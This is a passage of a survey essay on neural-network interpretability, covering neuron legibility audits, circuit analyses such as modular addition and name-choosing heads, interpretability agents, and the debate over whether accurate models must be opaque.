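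The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. Suppose its highest activation is 10, and it goes above 5 on 20 pieces of text, all about the Titanic, and lies between 1 and 5 on 980 more about other subjects. If only activations above half the maximum count, the neuron appears to have one job. If the strongest tenth of the 1,000 activations count, they include those 20 texts and another 80 about other subjects.

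Whether a neuron responds to "one thing" also depends on what people count as one thing. Related idioms in two languages could count as one or two. Some neurons appeared to respond to more things than they did because the auditing tool looked only at the preceding text. The Titanic neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places, but there it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

Cammarata acknowledges this in a long footnote. He had removed the number from a draft but restored it because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough guide. In the smaller sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a looser standard than responding to only one thing, since a neuron that responds to several related things would meet it.

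The essay and Anthropic's 2023 study differ partly over whether weak activations matter. Bricken's team deliberately included them in that study. Leaving them out is fair only if the model makes little use of them, and Goodfire's next paper measured how much the model uses them.

### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each piece of text, and a further, shared expert is always on.

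The experts that the router picks have 4,096 neurons between them in each layer. For each piece of text, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. By the rule used earlier to convert an autoencoder's loss into training compute, that is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the compute. This reduction is significant, but much smaller than the one OpenAI reported for GPT-4's autoencoder, which was equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the compute.

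A different 320 neurons may be the strongest on the next piece of text, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are useless. The test also left the shared expert unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test on 23 models and calculates that the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. If all the active neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to keep the rise in loss at the same 2.9%. Both figures still support the main point that a minority of activations accounts for most of the model's performance.

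The test justifies a narrower question: what neurons do when they fire strongly, which in this paper means above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations or below the 3rd. It doesn't show whether those activations can be interpreted, since a model could rely on a few hundred strong activations that nobody can explain.

It doesn't fully settle the argument with Anthropic, though. Bricken's team spaced its intervals by strength, and for a rarely active neuron, the top 3% of activations can range from fairly weak to the maximum. Some of the confusing examples from 2023 may therefore have been strong enough for Goodfire's rule to include them. In that case, the 0 out of 14 must be due to the small model or to what the rater could see.

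### From topics to functions

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron on a given text and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the texts by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

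Grouping texts by what the neuron does in them is a different test from the one most neurons failed in 2023. Two texts with nothing in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on what counts as a single concept, and they treat the similarity of the texts as secondary. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

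*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a clear case for looking at how a neuron affects the model's output. It describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

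Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so their support for reading neurons directly comes from outside Goodfire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact can be read from them together but not from any single one.

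### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also revived the 2023 method of judging a description by what someone can predict from it. This time, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

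Random text is a weak test of whether a neuron's description is precise. If a neuron detects Colorado, a judge given the vague description "American states" would do nearly as well as one given "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. Telling Colorado from Utah would be harder and would show whether the description is precise. Bricken's team had similarly criticized the original OpenAI scores, which mixed a neuron's strongest examples with random ones and so mainly tested whether GPT-4 could tell a large activation from zero.

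A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. This would be a problem for a monitor meant to detect a rare and dangerous topic, but not for a researcher who only wants a rough idea of what the neuron responds to.

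The simulation test is harder to pass. Ablating a neuron does some damage to the model's output. Tigges and colleagues put back activations that a model had predicted, piece by piece, from the description alone, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

share recovered = (damage after ablation − damage with simulation) ÷ (damage after ablation − damage at the ceiling)

The descriptions recovered 73% of the ceiling, which is the most that the test could have restored. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation would have reduced that rise to 0.002, the predicted activations would reduce it to about 0.004.

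This result answers much of the criticism from Huang and colleagues, whose audit had found little causal effect behind the 2023 descriptions. The work also does, on a small scale, what Bricken's team had proposed but found too expensive. They estimated in 2023 that simulating 100,000 features on a single long passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

The 73% figure covers only strong activations of one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model intact. Explaining an answer may require tracing it through several neurons in sequence. If each step kept 73% of what mattered and the losses compounded, five steps would keep about 21%. Real errors might partly cancel or grow faster than this, and simulating a whole layer from the descriptions of its neurons would show which.

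In a final test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion pieces, which is hard to do by luck. But the test has the same limit as the synthetic images researchers made for image networks, because someone can know what excites a neuron most without knowing what else excites it.

All these tests also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people originally wanted interpretability so they could foresee bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters asks for results on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, and proposes a good minimum standard, that people should learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than from reading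 the prompt.

### How other researchers reacted

The essay had an enthusiastic reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it, and a researcher at his company called it a "major moment in scientific history", as Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported. Several specialists were much cooler in the comments that *Media Monitor* summarised on 19 October:

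- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a top model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall state of interpretability.

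Potts had reason to be wary, because he had co-written the 2023 audit with Huang and Geiger, but he made these comments three weeks before the technical paper came out. "Hunch" was a fair word for a preliminary audit whose author said it should not be interpreted precisely, but it does not fit the ablation and simulation results, which anyone can try to repeat on an open model. His other point, about the underlying problems, is still strong.

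Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far. He described the news as good but not a full solution, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with him only in part on that last question. She too doubts that MLP neurons hold extra features in superposition, but she expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Space is much scarcer in the stream. In the GPT-2 model that OpenAI studied, 307,200 neurons all write to a list of 1,600 numbers, so they cannot each have a separate place in it.

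She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit to the network. As further evidence, she cites a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's weights, which found fewer working parts in the MLP layers than neurons. Her argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

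Goodfire's position is close to hers. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects the residual stream and attention to require different tools. The claim "Neural networks are already clean" is thus broader than the evidence, which concerns only MLP layers.

A practical comparison also counts against the strongest claims for reading neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such classifiers had also beaten autoencoder features in DeepMind's test the year before. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them requires no second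 network and introduces no reconstruction error.

### Whether 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of parts that someone can label, while Hilton's is the share of a model's inner workings, including how the parts combine, that researchers understand.

The share of neurons that can be read can be much larger than the share of the network that is understood. AlexNet has two layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 8,192 in all, with about 16.8 million weights between them. A person who had a correct label for every one of these neurons, but didn't know what any of the connections did, could say that 100% of the neurons were legible while having only one label for every 2,048 connections. In a language model, the labels would also leave out attention and the residual stream.

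Hilton's figure of 0.01% also has a weakness, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a model researchers understand. It is best read as a forceful way to say "almost nothing". Cammarata's number at least comes from an audit that other people can repeat with different thresholds.

Cammarata and Hilton disagree about how useful the labels are. If Cammarata is right, researchers with readable neurons should soon be able to explain whole computations, because they won't have to untangle the network first. If Hilton is right, they will have millions of accurate labels and still be unable to explain why a model did something surprising. Researchers could measure how useful the labels are by replacing every neuron in a model with predictions from its description and measuring the rise in loss. The result wouldn't depend on a threshold chosen by either side. This would test only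 the neurons, so someone would also have to explain how attention moves information between them.

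## Whether a network's computation can be traced step by step

Explaining an answer also requires tracing how neurons work together to produce it. In March 2020, when many people thought networks were inscrutable, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI bet that researchers could work this out too. *Zoom In* makes three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can study and understand them.
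- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even networks with different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

Olah's team described the claims as speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. The team had the least evidence for universality. It had noticed detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns in several image networks, but had not compared networks systematically.

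### Windows above wheels

A circuit for detecting cars shows what the second claim means. One neuron in Inception detects cars using earlier neurons that detect their parts. The layer is convolutional, so each connection is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each position in the patch of image that the neuron covers. The neuron looks for wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read this off the weights. (In the next layer, the car information spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which is the part Cammarata reinterpreted in 2026.)

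This kind of explanation is easy to test, because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. If someone swapped the wheel and window weights, the neuron should respond most strongly to upside-down cars. Olah's team ran a similar test on curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

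These circuits are tiny parts of a network. Larger circuits are harder to interpret if they contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the weight between them could represent any of 25 relationships.

### How a network adds

A whole computation is easier to trace in a network that does only one thing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it failed on the rest. It got nearly all of those right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late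 jump grokking.

Nanda's team worked out what the trained network was doing. It turns each number a into waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency w is 2πk/113, where k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. This network mainly used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and MLP stages then combine the waves for a and b using identities from school trigonometry:

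cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last set of weights uses these to give every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Here αₖ is the strength of each wave. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so every term peaks where c equals a + b. Subtracting 113 changes the angle by whole turns, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The network needs several frequencies because a single slow wave barely separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the answer one higher scores 0.998. With the network's five frequencies at equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one higher scores about −2.

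The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the team replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple wave formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

The explanation also accounted for the network's sudden improvement on new pairs during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do at each stage if it used only the five frequencies. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still failing on new pairs, so accuracy alone did not reveal it. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

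### The clock and the pizza

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks can learn to do the same sums in a different way. They named the algorithm from Nanda's team the Clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does. The Clock has to multiply waves together, which attention makes possible. When Zhong's team trained a transformer with constant attention weights, it seemed to use another method, which they called the Pizza.

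The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. At each frequency, the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A Pizza network should therefore give less decisive scores for such pairs, whereas the distance between the numbers should not affect how decisive a Clock network's scores are. When Zhong's team isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

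Both networks added perfectly, so no one could tell from their answers alone which algorithm each used. Many other networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks for later study.

In a December 2025 reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as two that Zhong's team had published, and studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. In the supposed Clock network, these neurons formed the same disc-shaped pattern as in the Pizza network, and their activity also depended on the distance between a and b. The team concluded that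 the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already argued that these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

These papers agree that the circular networks represent numbers as waves and that the scores peak at the right sum. They disagree about what the neurons compute in between, even though researchers had been studying these very small networks for almost three years. It is therefore risky to speak of "the" explanation of a network without saying how detailed that explanation is.

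A similar case gives some support to the view that a network's computation can be traced. Networks that multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. These networks had seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to a method of analysis that suited addition but not multiplication. Once researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

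### A circuit for choosing a name

Language models do many things at once, so researchers had to isolate one behaviour at a time. They often studied attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights and moves its own information between words.

One of the best-known kinds of attention head is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Harriet Vane" appeared earlier in a text and "Harriet" has just appeared again, an induction head attends to "Vane" and makes it more likely to be predicted next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds a record of the previous word to each word's list of numbers. "Vane" therefore carries a record of "Harriet", and the induction head uses that record to find it. Researchers check for induction heads with repeated sequences of random words, which knowledge of language doesn't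 help predict.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Ablations gave strong evidence for this in small models without MLP layers. In larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads appeared at the same point in training as a sharp rise in this ability.

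Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Working backwards from the output, they replaced a head's activations with ones from a sentence with three other names, but only along one route through the model at a time, and measured the effect on the answer. They found 26 heads that mostly carry out these steps:

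1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice and record where it first appeared.
2. Other heads pass this on and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The last heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang's team fixed every head outside it at its average activation. They measured the preference for "Mary" by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 in the full model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". With the circuit alone, it averaged about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's difference.

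This figure needs care because the averages came from sentences with the same grammar, so the fixed heads could still signal that a name should come next. The team also left the MLP layers running without explaining them, and the model could not do the task with only the first of those layers. A smaller circuit that lacked several of the 26 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, so a close match does not show that a circuit is complete.

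When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. The team therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the team chose heads at random or removed a whole group. But when an algorithm searched for the heads whose removal would best expose a difference, the scores differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the whole effect the team was trying to explain.

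Wang's team used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. Because the model finds the right name by detecting the repeated one, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. An extra sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra sentence about John did not raise it. The team acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

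### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing a single answer from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, researchers use the substitute to build an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Researchers group related features by hand to make the graph readable.

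In the best-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The team tested this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state is a step in the computation, since the replacement would not have produced the capital of California if the model had only memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

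The Dallas example is one of the successes. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the share could be quite different for a random sample of what people ask Claude. They also said that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs take the attention weights as given, so they cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas".

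Descriptions of the method differ on how completely it can trace a computation. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quotes a description in which the graphs can "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from prompt to response. The introduction quoted by jmason.ie (2026) uses "partially trace", which fits the results better. Willison also highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which supports a form of universality within one model.

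### Taking the weights apart

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so it is hard to relate to the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights directly. They wrote each table of weights, W, as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Each piece detects one pattern in its input, v꜀, and adds one pattern, u꜀, to the output. Training adjusts the pieces so that only a few matter for any given text, and the others can be switched off, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output much. The training procedure searches for the combinations that change the model's output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

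The team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 pieces. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. One piece in an attention layer responds to "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most of the attention pieces were spread over several heads, so a single head may not be the right unit for circuits like the one Wang's team found.

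With only the relevant pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 did about as badly by this measure while replacing only one layer, whereas Bushnaq's team replaced all the weights it had split up. The comparison is rough because the two models differ so much in size. When the team searched much longer for damaging combinations, the model's output broke down completely. Some pieces that seem irrelevant individually must therefore matter together, though Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good explanation should withstand every such search.

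### When several explanations fit

Zhong's networks raised the possibility that different algorithms could produce the same answers. In 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, showed that the problem can remain even when researchers look inside a single network. The team trained networks on simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the team to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Many different circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not single out one explanation.

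If two candidate circuits predict the same effects for every input and change that anyone cares about, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. But if they differ on unfamiliar inputs, a researcher who picks the wrong one will make wrong predictions where an explanation would be most useful. Stricter tests, such as the one Bushnaq's team built into training, rule out some of the candidates.

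*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. If those neurons continue to control the answers, people have a reason to trust the model on untested additions. But the paper warns that calling these neurons "the" addition circuit hides something important.

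In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model with causal tracing barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit to change that fact. Researchers had previously assumed that finding where a fact was stored would show them where to change it. Causal tracing scrambles the model's input, restores the original activations one place at a time, and looks for the place where this brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues compared the tracing results with the results of editing the weights of different layers.

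This means that a successful edit is weak evidence that someone has found where the model stores a fact. Causal tracing may still find the right place, because information about a fact passes through many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what another has retrieved. Bushnaq's team had more success with an edit based on a detailed explanation. They rewrote by hand the part of their small model that predicts emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

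### What a circuit costs

Nanda's team wrote that its analysis of a one-layer network took a lot of manual work. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 such prompts would take about a year and a half of full-time work.

In 2026 several groups gave this work to AI agents. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built to contain known circuits. The agents examined each part of a circuit, proposed what it did, and tested the proposal by changing the part's activations. The best agent chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of the parts, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Another agent correctly identified the task a network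 performed for 83% of the networks. The agents' detailed descriptions were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

The agents always started with a circuit that someone else had already located. The stronger agents usually had sensible ideas but often tested them badly, with incomplete plans or code that failed to run. The best agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 parts of a circuit for adding three numbers, which Llama-3-8B had learned in ordinary training.

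Agents can also seem better at this than they are. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on six published circuits, and it appeared competitive with human experts. But the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published answers. It also did about as well when it was given a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

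The human answers were not always reliable either. Experts had labelled one head as attending to the previous word, but in a broader sample of 150 texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that agents gained no clear advantage from current tools for looking inside models. These tools include activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

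## Whether accuracy and size make networks harder to understand

Researchers have explained small, weak networks far more fully than large, capable ones. This fits a common belief that a model must become harder to understand as it becomes more accurate. The best-known illustration of that belief is a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which Gunning (2016) presented in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* to researchers hoping to join its new explainable AI programme. The chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability for the learning methods of the time. It places deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable, and methods such as random forests in between.

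The chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, and the slide labels explainability "notional". DARPA had made the same claim in words a day earlier, in its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). The call asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, though it said only that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable.

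DARPA saw this tension as a reason to fund research. It planned to support deep learning methods that learn more explainable features, readable models with higher accuracy, and tools like LIME that approximate any black box with a simpler model. Eleven teams worked on these from 2017 to 2021. By the end, the programme's managers had found evidence that training a system to explain its answers can improve its performance by giving it extra guidance about what to learn, though they did not claim that it always does.

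### The asthma rule

The belief also had support from real cases. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The paper compares the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The project chose logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, even though it scored 0.77 on one set of patients and neural networks scored 0.86.

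The reason was that a third, readable system had learned from the data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than average. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger. The project's researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but could not tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

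Twenty years later, Caruana's team went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and trained a model of this form:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk score. The last sum covers ten pairs of facts whose combination also affects the score, and a doctor can view each pair as a coloured map. The model therefore consists of 56 pictures, and a doctor who disagrees with one can redraw or delete it.

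The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and the team could correct this by changing one term. It had learned the same about chest pain and chronic lung disease, probably because those patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of this work, reports that nobody in the 1990s knew about the chest pain problem because the rule-based system had learned no rule about it. The project's researchers had therefore been right to fear further hidden patterns.

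The readable model scored 0.858, ahead of the two unreadable methods in the comparison, random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it was 0.0002 behind boosted trees. Neither comparison included a neural network. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put them level with the readable model or slightly ahead. They had beaten logistic regression by 0.09 on the other set of patients, but Caruana's team did not use that set. The results show that a readable model can compete with complicated ones on hospital records, but not that the 1990s project lost no accuracy by rejecting its neural networks.

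### Whether good test results are enough

In December 2017, at the conference where Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, four researchers debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. The conference lists the event as *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), and the fourth speaker was Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University. Caruana and Simard, both from Microsoft, argued that it does. They also helped organise the symposium that hosted the debate, according to its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

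LeCun argued on the other side that testing is ultimately what matters. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve a new drug because it has passed a series of trials, starting with animals. Caruana replied that testing misses some faults unless people can see what the model has learned, and gave the pneumonia case as an example.

The asthma rule is a strong example because ordinary testing rewards it. Researchers usually test a model on patients they set aside from the same records. The asthmatics among those patients had received the same intensive care, so a model scores better if it rates asthmatics as low-risk. A clinical trial in which the model decided who went home could expose the fault, but only by harming some of the asthmatics in it. Drugs do go through such trials, but many models do not, which weakens LeCun's comparison.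 *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey with the same title as the symposium, points out that fertility clinics choose embryos with black-box models that no one has put through a randomised trial.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, agreed with LeCun in stronger terms. In a December 2018 interview with Wired, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either, and that someone who has to justify a hiring decision will make up a story. He wanted regulators to judge systems by their performance. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* gives another of his examples, that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

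In February 2020 Hinton made the argument on Twitter by asking whether a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate should be illegal if a cancer patient could choose between it and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes a reply from Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, who asked about the other 10%. The AI might have been trained mostly on data from white men and do consistently worse on everyone else.

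Suppose the AI surgeon cures 95% of one group, which makes up four fifths of all patients, and 70% of the rest. Its overall cure rate is 90%, but a patient in the smaller group would do better with the human surgeon, who cures 80%. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética*, an article in a University of Chile magazine, also bases the choice on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

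Crawford's objection does not refute Hinton, because a hospital can measure cure rates for each group without knowing how the AI surgeon works. But someone has to think of the right groups first. The pneumonia researchers would have known to check asthmatics only because they had already seen the problem in a readable model, and they never thought to check patients with chest pain. Hinton is right that people cannot explain much of their own judgement either, but that is as much a reason to test doctors carefully as it is to excuse AI systems. His question also leaves out a third option, an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate whose reasoning people can follow.

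### Where readable models keep up

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued that this third option usually exists. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her example was DARPA's chart, which she called "phony baloney" in later slides (Rudin, 2021). She asked how anyone could have produced it from data, since it would hardly be fair to compare a decision tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018.

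Rudin's best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person. She reports that three if-then rules, based mainly on age and the number of past crimes, are just as accurate. Using more inputs also makes errors more likely. If each of 137 facts has an independent 1% chance of being entered wrongly, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%.

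COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so outperforming it is little evidence about neural networks. More broadly, Rudin argues that on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning), deep networks and other complicated methods often do no better than simple models. In her own work on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance on a fixed dataset by at most 1%. The large gains came when people could see what a model was doing and then noticed and fixed errors in the data. *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), an interview with Rudin, adds that she had started that project with a black box whose repair suggestions made no sense.

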